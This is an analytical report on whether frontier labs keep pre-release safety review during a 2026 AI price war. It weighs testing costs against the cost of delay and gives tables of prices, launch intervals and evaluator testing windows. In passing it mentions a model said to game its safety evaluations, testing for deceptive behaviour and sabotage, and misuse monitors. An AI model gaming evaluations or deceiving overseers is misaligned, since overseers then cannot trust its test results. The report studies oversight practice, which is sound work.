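# Will AI Labs Keep Reviewing Models Before Release During a Price War? Evidence, Base Rates and Indicators

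## What pre-deployment review consists of and how it can erode

Pre-deployment review is the work an AI company does to check a new model for danger before customers can use it. Staff test the model's capabilities and safeguards, sometimes let outsiders test both, write up the results and decide whether to release the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and the other companies that train the most capable models, usually called frontier labs, built up this practice from 2023 onward, mostly through promises. In 2026 the same companies cut prices sharply and released models weeks apart. Review costs money and delays launches, which raises the worry that it will weaken. How likely that is depends a good deal on what counts as weakening, because a lab can keep one part of a review while losing another.

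A safety framework is a lab's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, an AI governance research centre. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates models, lists what such policies share: conditions for halting development, tests that do not underestimate the model's capabilities, set times for running those tests, internal and external oversight, and a procedure for updating the policy.

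### From checkpoint to release

An OpenAI model is a convenient example because OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lays out the steps one by one. Some details may change because OpenAI was rewriting the document in August 2026, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

Before testing a model, a lab must decide whether it needs a review. OpenAI requires one for every frontier model it plans to release to the public, but for a distilled model, a smaller one trained to imitate a larger one, only if it proves unexpectedly capable. Labs often make their cheaper models by distillation, so a lab may release a cheap model based only on its review of the larger one. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, decides doubtful cases.

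Testers next run capability tests on a near-final checkpoint, a copy of the model saved late in training. They use a variant that almost never refuses a request and give it the best tools they have, because they want to know the most an attacker could get out of it. The tests cover three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the model's ability to speed up AI research. In each area, a model reaches the High threshold if it makes an existing route to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and the Critical threshold if it opens a new route. Severe harm means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For biology, High means that the model gives real help to a novice with basic training who wants to make a known threat.

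Most of these tests are automated, with a warning score that OpenAI sets in advance. The results go into a Capabilities Report. The advisers then either judge whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a "deep dive", which can include laboratory studies and red-teaming (experts trying to make the model do harm). OpenAI treats the results of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do.

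Who does this work at OpenAI is in dispute. OpenAI (2025) credited a preparedness team with identifying, forecasting and quantifying dangerous capabilities. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains.

Labs want to know how a model tends to behave as well as what it can do. A model may be capable of serious harm but reliably decline to cause it, and a fairly weak model may still give a user a dangerous drug dose. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) reserves the term "safety eval" for tests of a model's tendency to cause or contribute to harm. OpenAI also monitors models during training and internal use and runs adversarial audits to find out how they behave in unscripted situations. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes these methods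 and the limits of each.

If a model reaches High, or looks likely to, staff list the ways the harm could occur, match each to a safeguard, and decide how to measure whether the safeguard works. Typical safeguards are training the model to refuse, running monitors that catch misuse, and limiting access to vetted customers. The resulting Safeguards Report includes an estimate of the remaining risk. The advisers can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones or a narrower launch. They are instructed to keep any further demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", which tilts the review slightly towards release.

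External evaluators may come in at either stage to test the model or check the lab's own tests. Some are private, such as METR, and some are governmental, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. They receive access to the model or to the lab's documents and report back their findings. They cannot veto a release, and often have no right to take part in the review. OpenAI brings in third parties for deeper capability testing "when available and feasible". Its newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy regulators, says only that the company "may" seek outside input.

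Anthropic's rules are stricter about who may review but looser about when a review is required. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) bars reviewing organisations from having a financial interest in the company and requires the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that shares in Anthropic's governance, to approve the choice. But Anthropic has to commission a review only when the Trust asks for one, or when its risk report covers a model capable of automating AI research and the public version omits so much that readers cannot judge the report. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reported that both labs were expanding their work with outside evaluators, amid questions about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence.

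Some outside testing happens after release, too late to affect the launch, so it doesn't count as pre-deployment review. The security company Gray Swan runs new models through its own benchmarks and publishes the scores; its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* had 78 model reports by late 2026. Buyers and journalists can still use these reports.

A system card, which some labs call a model card, is the report on safety tests that a lab publishes with a model. For major launches, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, the results in each area and its reasons for releasing the model, with any redactions it thinks necessary. Anthropic also publishes system cards, and every three to six months it adds a Risk Report covering all its models. It must do a separate analysis if a new model is significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed. Nobody can block a release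 at this step, but the card is most of what outsiders see of a review, and the lab writes it. GovAI similarly says that Anthropic's newer reports are useful but still rely largely on self-reporting.

At OpenAI, the chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the release decision. The same leadership appoints the advisers for one-year terms and can decide without them, so they cannot "filibuster", in the framework's word. The board may reverse the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer approve the risk assessment and any release plans that follow from it, and the board and the Trust normally hear afterwards. Both bodies must approve beforehand if the case for going ahead leans heavily on the argument that rival labs pose the same risks anyway. So at both companies the person who answers for revenue also makes or shares in the final decision,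 and the checks on that person come mostly from bodies above the review rather than from within it.

### Why people call it a norm

Pre-deployment review began as a norm, an expectation without a law behind it. At the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, four major developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had not yet given the UK institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The next month, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which include a pledge not to develop or deploy models whose severe risks they cannot mitigate. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records further signatories up to February 2025. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of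 deep learning, welcomed the pledge but said in a statement quoted by Tech Monitor that it "will obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

Some of those measures now exist. OpenAI wrote its governance framework to comply with California's frontier AI law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and the framework commits the company not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. OpenAI itself sets the risk tiers that define what is acceptable. Much else is still a promise. In December 2026 Anthropic was still describing its policy as "voluntary". *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written by the person who led the work on the current version, concedes that readers could easily have taken earlier versions for a binding vow to stop under certain conditions, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. In *We Must Pace the Frontier,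 Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that safety depends on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back. A price war can weaken their willingness where no rule requires them to do so.

### Existence, depth and force

Erosion is a lasting change in which a lab stops reviewing models before release, reviews them less thoroughly, or gives the results less weight in release decisions. One of these can happen without the others.

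Existence is whether a review takes place. If a lab answers a rival's price cut by launching a new mid-priced model within the week without a system card, customers cannot tell whether staff tested it. Either way, the lab has not completed a review, because a review includes a written report. An innocent explanation to rule out first is that the model may be a distilled version of one the lab has already reviewed, and so outside the framework.

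Depth is how much time and access the review gets. Suppose outside evaluators used to receive a near-final model four weeks before launch and now receive it four days before. Four days is enough for automated tests, but not for a laboratory study or an attack that takes an expert two weeks to work out. The system card could still look much like the last one, with a heading and a score for every danger. Access can also shrink without readers noticing, for example if evaluators get only the version of the model that refuses dangerous requests and not the one that reveals its full ability.

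Force is whether the review can change or stop a release. In this case, the hypothetical lab gives its red team a month, and the team breaks the biological safeguards in an afternoon and reports it. The advisers recommend a delay, but the chief executive accepts the remaining risk and the model ships on the planned date. The system card discloses all of this. The review has existence and depth, but it is worth very little because its findings did not change the decision to release.

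OpenAI's rules give its chief executive the power to do this. A narrower provision also lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the adjustment and stay more protective than the rival.

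Review results do sometimes affect what a lab does. In September 2026 OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and its *Path to Astra* links that finding to stronger safeguards. The new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, Constantin reported, which is a real cost for a company competing on price. A lab can also delay releases without a bad result on a particular model. Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 so that safety measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

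### Erosion and legitimate change

Labs often change their reviews, and many of the changes are sensible, so a forecaster who counts every dropped test as erosion will overestimate how much has occurred.

In October 2024, Anthropic published an account of its first year under its own policy. It had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and used the extra time to get better at drawing out what the model could do. One late round does not show a lasting decline in review. Anthropic then extended the interval between rounds to six months to avoid rushed work. This may have made each round more thorough, although it looks like a loosening. Anthropic also acknowledged that some tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model try several times and taking the best answer, so those tests fell short in depth even though no rule had changed.

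Dropping a test does no harm if the test no longer provides useful information. OpenAI used to re-run its capability tests on the model with safeguards switched on. It now considers that approach flawed and assesses each safeguard directly. In February 2026 Anthropic found that it now needed a lot of subjective judgment to confidently rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It still judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold. Rather than rely on that judgment alone, it also published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

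Persuasion is a harder case. OpenAI removed it from its framework in 2025 because, it said, the risks did not fit its definition of severe harm, and it would handle them through usage policies and investigations of misuse. That argument is about which harms matter enough, not whether the tests worked. Someone who thinks mass manipulation is a grave danger can fairly call the removal a narrowing of review. OpenAI has since brought manipulation back as a category in its governance framework, where it still prefers monitoring after release to testing beforehand.

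Automation can make a review look much less thorough than it is. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applied a statistical method from educational testing to eight safety benchmarks and 192 language models. For several of the benchmarks, about ten questions, each chosen based on the model's earlier answers, were enough to recover the full score at 97–99% less cost. A lab could spend that much less on those benchmarks and lose almost no information, though the short test would still miss whatever the full one missed.

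A better test for erosion is whether the lab has checked the new method against the old. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes how the company built an automated red-teaming system and compared it with the bug bounties, paid hunts for weaknesses, that it ran on its biological weapons safeguards between April and September 2026. OpenAI likewise designed its automated tests for a faster pace of releases and uses periodic deep dives to validate them. Review would erode if the deep dives lapsed and only the automated tests continued, even if every score still appeared in the system card. It would also erode if a lab dropped a slow test in launch week and never delivered the replacement it had promised.

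### Why a forecast has to name one

Two forecasters who agree on every fact may answer the question "Will labs still review their models at the end of 2027?" differently, depending on what they count as review. One who thinks of system cards may answer "almost certainly", while one who thinks of a chief executive overruling the advisers may answer "probably not".

The evidence for each property also differs. Anyone can check on launch day whether a review exists by looking for a published system card. Depth is harder to check, because the length of testing is not among the items that OpenAI specifically promises to publish. Force is visible only when a review finds a problem, so a year in which every model passes provides almost no evidence of it, however many system cards the labs publish. The properties can also move in opposite directions at the same time. For example, a law that requires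 a report helps keep reviews in existence, while a shorter gap between launches leaves fewer days for the testing behind that report.

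## How falling AI prices press on review

AI companies bill business customers by the token, which is a word or a piece of one. They charge one price for tokens the customer sends, a higher price for tokens the model writes, and a much lower price for cached input, which is text the model has already processed in the same job. All three prices fell fast in the summer and autumn of 2026. Whether these cuts endanger review depends on how the labs paid for them and which costs of review are large enough to influence a decision.

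### The price war of 2026

Chinese labs cut prices first. In late May, DeepSeek, whose open-weight models anyone can download and run, lowered the price of its V4-Pro by 75%. An industry insider quoted in Global Times' *Global AI token prices plunge as technology improves* (2026) put DeepSeek's prices close to the cost of the electricity. In June, Google cut its entry-level subscription from $7.99 to $4.99 a month, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Price War Is Great News for Consumers* (2026).

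OpenAI made its biggest cut on July 30, when it took 80% off Luna, the cheapest of the three sizes of GPT-5.6 (Sol, Terra and Luna) it had previewed in June. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) put the cut three weeks after launch, whereas such cuts often come months later. Woolf's *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (2026) points out that at the old price Luna would have lost to DeepSeek V4 Pro on OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost. At the new price, Willison (2026) noted, Luna was cheaper than Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and its input cost a fifth as much as that of Anthropic's cheapest model. OpenAI also cut Terra by 20%, to $2 for input and $12 for output. That was less than the $3 and $15 for Kimi K3, a Chinese model, according to *中美AI大模型竞争加剧* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

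On September 22 the two American labs launched cheaper models within hours of each other. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol performed poorly, and the company released GPT-6.1 Sol a week later. The table gives prices in dollars per million tokens, as Woolf lists them.

| Date (2026) | Model | Input | Output | Cached input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.0028 |
| June 26 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5 | 30 | 0.50 |
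| June 26 | GPT-5.6 Luna | 1 | 6 | 0.10 |
| June 30 | Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 | 10 | 0.20 |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | 5 | 25 | 0.50 |
| July 30 | GPT-5.6 Luna, new price | 0.20 | 1.20 | 0.02 |
| August 21 | GPT-5.6 Sol, three-month discount | 4 | 20 | 0.40 |
| September 1 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 10 | 50 | 0.25 |
| September 3 | GPT-6 Astra | 10 | 50 | 1 |
| September 22 | GPT-6 Sol | 2 | 10 | 0.20 |
| September 22 | GPT-6 Luna | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
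| September 22 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 20 | 0.20 |
| September 29 | GPT-6.1 Sol | 2 | 10 | 0.10 |

The last column, the price of cached input, matters most for coding agents. An agent rereads the whole conversation at every step, so cached input makes up 96–99% of its user's token spending, by Woolf's estimate. Fable 5.1 kept Fable 5's input and output prices but cut the cached price by 75%, which made it 70–75% cheaper to use in a coding agent.

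The cuts continued into the autumn. Yicai, a Chinese financial outlet, reported that OpenAI halved the price of a new model on October 26, the day Anthropic filed to go public (吕, *Anthropic更新招股书*, 2026).

Prices had been falling for years before this. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, summarise work at Epoch AI, a research group, which found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a score of 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3. Under 18 months later, Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites other estimates, which range from about a threefold to a thousandfold decline a year, depending on the benchmark and the level of performance.

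The price of a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, at 66% a quarter, and the decline slows to 32% a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance before competition and better technology remove it. A decline of 66% a quarter is about 8% a week, so if a lab holds a new model back for a month, the same performance may cost over 25% less by the time it is released.

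### Efficiency or margin

A lab can cut its prices and still have as much money for review as before if its serving costs also fall and it sells enough additional tokens. Suppose it charges $1 for a million tokens and spends 50 cents serving them. If it halves only the price, it keeps nothing. If its engineers also halve the serving cost, its margin stays at 50%, but it keeps 25 cents per million tokens instead of 50, so it must sell twice as many to pay for the same testing staff.

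Both American labs attribute their price cuts to efficiency. Anthropic said that Opus 5.5 needs less compute (processing power) than Opus 5 and that the price reflects this. OpenAI gave a similar reason for GPT-6 Sol and Luna, according to *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026).

Outsiders can partly check the explanation for Luna's July price cut. In *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026), OpenAI credits its Sol model with helping to cut serving costs by 20% and with making token generation over 15% more efficient. If the two gains are separate and both apply to Luna, they lower its serving cost by about 30%. Luna's price fell by 80%, so on those gains alone, OpenAI would still cover its serving costs only if its margin on Luna had been above 71% before the cut.

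That margin isn't impossible. OpenAI also describes improvements it doesn't quantify, such as better routing of requests and models that take fewer steps to finish a task, and these may be large. It may also have set Luna's launch price high. The most likely explanation is a mix of real savings, a high launch price and a reduced profit margin, in proportions that outsiders can't work out. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils Lehr raised the related possibility that AI prices are falling partly because investors are covering the companies' losses.

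Ara Kharazian, lead economist at the spending-management company Ramp, is more skeptical of the efficiency explanation. Kharazian told Nolan that the price war is reducing both labs' ability to profit from AI, because they are moving customers to cheaper models while discounting the expensive ones.

Company accounts give only a rough idea of margins. According to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), Anthropic took in 67 cents for every dollar it spent on compute in the last quarter of 2025 and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. The figure fell to $1.72 in the third quarter. The investment research firm Sacra cautions that this ratio is not a gross margin, because the compute bill covers more than serving customers.

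*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reported that Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million over the same two quarters. The price war probably explains little of this. In the third quarter, Anthropic bought $5 billion of expensive short-term compute and booked about $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. It cut Fable and Opus prices in September, the last month of the quarter, so the fourth-quarter results will be the first to show the full effect of those cuts.

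OpenAI's accounts look much worse. It lost $13.5 billion on operations in its latest quarter, and its annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a year) was $50 billion at the end of November. That was about the same as two months earlier and 20% below the company's hopes, according to Wall Street Journal sources cited by Landymore (2026) in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*. But OpenAI was already making heavy losses before the price war. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, puts OpenAI's 2025 spending at $34 billion and its revenue at $13.07 billion.

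### Investors and the Anthropic listing

Both labs were courting investors while they cut prices. When Anthropic first filed to go public in June, its corporate customers were starting to object to their bills. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cited a Bain survey of nearly 1,000 companies in which 40% reported cost savings from AI of less than 10%. By August, investors wanted proof that AI spending could pay off, according to Stenlund's *Priskrig mellan ChatGPT och Anthropic* (2026). In October, Hindustan Times' *The AI Price War Is Heating Up* (2026) said both companies needed to show Wall Street a sustainable business before they listed.

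Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth then slowed from 144% to 47% in the third quarter, when revenue reached $17 billion, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. The valuation investors had in mind fell from about $2 trillion to about $1.5 trillion, according to 吕. OpenAI lowered its funding round target from $30 billion to $20 billion. Anthropic still raised $81 billion when it listed in November.

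Anthropic also has bills that don't shrink when it delays a model. It has committed about $895 billion to buying and renting computing capacity, of which about $70 billion, or $1.3 billion a week, falls due in the year from October 2026. That is about as much as it took in per week in the third quarter. Tully found that Anthropic could not cancel 70%, by value, of its main contracts, which were then worth $630 billion. To meet these commitments, Anthropic needs its revenue to keep growing, and that growth comes from new models. It does not need to save a few million dollars on tests, since it held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments even before the listing.

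Shareholders can't simply order Anthropic to ship faster. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company must by law balance their financial interests against those of the people it affects and against its stated public purpose. The Long-Term Benefit Trust generally elects most of the board, and a company organised by the co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters, so other investors cannot outvote it on those matters. Investors who dislike a delay can still sell their shares, which makes it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money later.

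Investors are still likely to notice delays. Before the listing, Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* advised them to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow releases or limit what Anthropic earns from its best models. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the filing plays down how much Anthropic would give up for safety, and interprets it as ruling out a unilateral slowdown. In all this coverage, investors ask about profits and growth, and none of it reports an investor asking for a shorter review.

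### Four routes from price to review

Low token prices could weaken review through the cost of testing, the revenue lost while a model awaits release, the number of cheap models to review, and competition between testers and customers for compute.

The cost of testing is the most obvious way falling prices could put pressure on review, but probably the weakest. No lab seems to have published the full cost of a pre-release review. Benchmark questions are the simplest part and cost little. By Epoch AI's figures, a thousand questions cost $300 at 30 cents each, or 40 cents in total at Luna's rate. Most of the money goes on people, laboratory studies and long runs in which a model works as an agent. Suppose 100 staff, each costing $500,000 a year, work on one review for six weeks, and the lab spends another $5 million on compute and outside evaluators. The total is about $11 million, or 0.02%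 of a year's revenue for a lab that takes in $50 billion.

Acting on a review's findings can cost a lab more than the review itself. If a lab spends 50 cents serving a million tokens, monitoring like Astra's, with its 20% overhead, adds 10 cents. If the lab charges $1, its profit falls from 50 cents to 40. If a price war has already pushed the price down to 60 cents, the monitoring eliminates the profit. Thin margins therefore give a lab more reason to dispute findings that would permanently raise its costs than to stop reviewing models.

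Price competition also leads labs to release more models. Between June 26 and September 29, OpenAI and Anthropic announced at least 11, counting Terra, and only Fable 5.1 and Astra sold at the top price of $10 and $50. If the same staff had to fully review all 11, each would get less attention, and the labs could easily justify doing less on the cheaper ones. But Anthropic says its cheaper Opus 5.5 performs at the level of Fable 5.1, and Woolf found GPT-6.1 Sol, also cheaper, comparable to Astra. A lab that used price to judge danger would therefore review models too lightly even when they were nearly as capable as its flagship.

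Luna's price cut on July 30 shows a related gap. OpenAI's framework calls for a review when the company releases a new model, and the cut left the model unchanged. Yet anyone, including someone automating fraud or looking for software flaws, could now run Luna five times as much on the same budget. A review that assumed the old price would have underestimated such misuse.

Cheaper tokens lead customers to use more of them, which increases demand for compute. Data from Vercel, a software company that routes requests to many models, showed that the cost per token in October was 43% of its April level while total spending rose, so customers must have used more than twice as many tokens. Anthropic was so short of capacity that it bought $5 billion of it at premium rates in a single quarter. During such a shortage, chips used for safety tests can't serve paying customers. Still, Epoch AI's *Our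 latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure in that quarter at nearly $10 billion, and a test programme that used $5 million of compute would take about 0.05% of that. There is no public evidence that either lab has moved compute from testing to customers. A shortage is more likely to disrupt testing when testers need a large block of chips in the same week as a launch.

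### What a week's delay costs

A lab loses much more revenue to delay than it spends on the tests. For illustration, a lab with $50 billion in annual revenue, which happens to match OpenAI's figure, takes in about $960 million a week. If a new model would add 5% to that, each week of delay costs about $48 million, or nearly $7 million a day. The whole $11 million review therefore costs less than a two-day delay.

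The 5% is the least reliable number in the example. OpenAI's revenue grew by about 50% between the second and third quarters of 2026, when it was selling GPT-5.6 and then Astra. Revenue stopped growing after GPT-6.2, and *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) described that model's debut as disappointing. So one model might add far more than 5%, or almost nothing. A week's delay would cost about $10 million if the model added 1% and $192 million if it added 20%.

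Lost revenue also overstates lost profit, since the lab saves the cost of serving the tokens it doesn't sell. At a 50% margin, the $48 million of lost revenue is $24 million of lost profit, and at 20% it is under $10 million. A price war that squeezes margins therefore reduces the profit lost in each week of delay. But a delay may also lose customers for good, because switching is easy. A programmer can try a rival's model by changing one setting, as Woolf points out, and may not come back. A lab trying to raise money on its growth may also care more about lost revenue than lost profit.

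A test delays a launch only if it finishes after everything else is ready. A lab can run many tests while other staff finish the product and write the announcement. The tests at risk are the slow ones that finish last, such as a laboratory study or an outside team's search for weaknesses. A lab that wanted to protect its launch date would gain more by dropping a cheap test that takes three weeks than an expensive one that takes a day. Pressure to avoid delay therefore threatens the depth of review first, and a lab could cut the slow work without spending less on testing. How many days labs leave for slow tests depends on the intervals between their launches.

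For a cheap model, the review can cost more than the delay. If a small model would add only 0.1% to the lab's revenue, a week's delay costs about $1 million, so an $11 million review costs as much as 11 weeks of delay. That gives the lab a reason to review the model less, or to rely on the review of a larger related model.

### Why the pressure may be weak

Business customers may pay for reliable models, which would reward labs for testing. Fable 5.1 and Astra both launched at $10 and $50 during the price war, and in July OpenAI kept the price of its strongest GPT-5.6 model unchanged while cutting the prices of the smaller ones. Falling prices also needn't shrink a lab's income. In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, an analyst argues that Anthropic can avoid a drop in income if use of its models grows faster than prices fall.

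But customers care mainly about the parts of a review that affect them. A bank may leave a supplier whose agent leaks its records or deletes its files. It has much less reason to care whether the same model would help a novice make a pathogen, because the victims would be other people. Demand for reliability therefore gives labs a much weaker reason to keep the tests for catastrophic misuse, which are central to the safety frameworks, than to keep the tests that matter to customers.

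Opus 5.5 is some evidence that a lab can compete on price without cutting review. Anthropic said the model went through its most rigorous alignment testing so far, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Outside groups also evaluated it, and it launched with cybersecurity and biology safeguards that Anthropic had previously kept for Fable 5.1, on a day when both labs cut prices. The evidence is limited because it covers one launch, as described by the company selling the model. A visibly weak review would also have been unusually embarrassing for Anthropic, because its chief executive had called for an industry slowdown days earlier.

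Cheaper inference (running a finished model) also makes testing cheaper. A lab can use a model like Luna to attack a new model thousands of times or to grade its answers, which would have been prohibitively expensive in early 2025. The saving is smaller for the model under test. Epoch AI's 13-fold price decline is for reaching a fixed score, but testers have to run the newest model at full strength, and Astra's input price is ten times what Luna's was in June. Cheap inference also doesn't shorten a laboratory study or give an outside expert more days before the launch.

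## Release intervals and the time left for testing

In September 2026 OpenAI released four models in 27 days. Earlier, GPT-4 and an upgrade of it were the company's flagship for fourteen months, from March 2023 to May 2024. Launches this close together give the same testers more models to review. Each launch also adds a deadline for slow tests, which a lab has the most reason to drop. Frequent launches don't necessarily shorten each review, because a lab can test one model while it trains the next.

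### How often the labs launch

The table below covers OpenAI and Anthropic from June to November 2026, when both were cutting prices. Anthropic sells its flagship as Fable to general customers and as Mythos, which has lighter safeguards, to vetted organisations. The table lists GPT-5.6 under July 9, the day it went live, which was 13 days after the US government cleared it on June 26, according to Callahan in *GPT-5.6 Can Game Its Safety Evaluations. The Government Cleared It Anyway*.

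| Lab and tier | Launches in 2026 | Days between launches | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, flagship | Mythos 5 (June 9), Fable 5.1 (September 1), Fable 5.2 (November 9) | 84, 69 | 76.5 |
| Anthropic, cheaper | Sonnet 5 (June 30), Opus 5 (July 24), Opus 5.5 (September 22) | 24, 60 | 42 |
| Anthropic, all | The six above | 21, 24, 39, 21, 48 | 24 |
| OpenAI, flagship | GPT-5.6 Sol (July 9), GPT-6 Astra (September 3) | 56 | 56 |
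| OpenAI, cheaper | GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna (July 9), GPT-6 Sol and Luna (September 22), GPT-6.1 Sol (September 29) | 75, 7 | 41 |
| OpenAI, all | The seven above | 56, 19, 7 | 19 |

These medians are based on very few launches, and the table leaves out models without a firm date, such as GPT-6.2. Still, the cheaper models clearly account for most of the closely spaced launches. Each lab went eight to twelve weeks between flagships but only about three weeks between launches of any kind.

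Median intervals for each year back to 2023 would depend heavily on which minor updates count as launches and on whether to count Google's previews, which often come months before the final version. A few firm dates give some idea of the change. OpenAI released o1-preview 122 days after GPT-4o in 2024, about twice the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra. Anthropic's leading models were already arriving quickly before the price war. Sonnet 4.5 launched in September 2025, Opus 4.5 followed 56 days later, and Opus 4.6 came 73 days after that, in February 2026.

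### How long evaluators get

Some labs and evaluators report testing time as days of access, some as days of work, and some give only the date testing began. Most of the figures below come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a compilation by miclchen that quotes system cards and evaluators' reports. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research for it and a human spot-checked the results. The figure for Sonnet 4 comes from *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). AISI is the UK's AI Security Institute, CAISI is its American counterpart, and SecureBio is a biosecurity organisation.

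| Launch | Evaluator | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Outside experts | Recruitment began about 7 months before launch | Published |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Testers | 6 months | Unnamed sources |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | Outside groups | "A number of weeks" | Published |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Red-teamers | About 2.5 months before launch | Inferred from published dates |
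| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | Published |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About 1 week | Published |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | Published |
| o3, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or 3 weeks (METR) | Published |
| New OpenAI models, April 2025 | Staff and outside testers | "Just days" | Unnamed sources |
| Claude Sonnet 4, May 2025 | Outside evaluators | 1 week | Published |
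| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks of work, starting 4 weeks before launch | Published |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AISI | Access 7 days before launch | Published |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks | Published |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI; CAISI | 8 days; 1 week | Published |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI; CAISI | 3 working days; 1 week | Published |
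| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | Published |
| Several labs' models, July 2026 | Some testers | Days instead of weeks | Unnamed sources |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | METR | 10 business days | Published |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | METR | 10 business days | Published |

The "just days" figure for testing reported in April 2025 comes from a Financial Times story based on eight people, including OpenAI staff and outside testers. According to TechBriefly (2025), they said such evaluations would normally take several months. Published figures partly support their account. METR had earlier been given only six days with o1-preview and seven with GPT-4.5. But it had at least 15 days with o3, which one of the newspaper's sources was testing, so the shorter testing times didn't affect every evaluator equally.

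The same sources said that testers found some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities only after two months. Of the later testing windows in the table, only GPT-4o's would have been long enough to find a comparable danger at that pace. Testers now have better tools and know more about where to look, so this comparison probably exaggerates what is lost with shorter windows. But it shows why cutting testing from months to weeks matters more than cutting it from three weeks to two.

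That large fall had happened by September 2024, well before the price war of 2026. Since then METR's testing time has increased. It had about a week for three models up to February 2025, and two or three weeks for the five later models in the table. It had ten business days for both Mythos 5.1 (METR, 2026) and Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026). But AISI's time fell from eight days for Opus 4.5 to three working days for its successor. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, received Opus 4.6 less than two weeks before launch and declined to give a formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take much longer.

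The published testing windows show little sign of a general decline in length during the price war, but they are a selected sample, since many labs had outsiders test a model without disclosing for how long, as miclchen points out. The windows are also short by the standard of the EU's code of practice, under which at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues argue that with three weeks or less, evaluators can run existing benchmarks and basic attacks but usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that failed.

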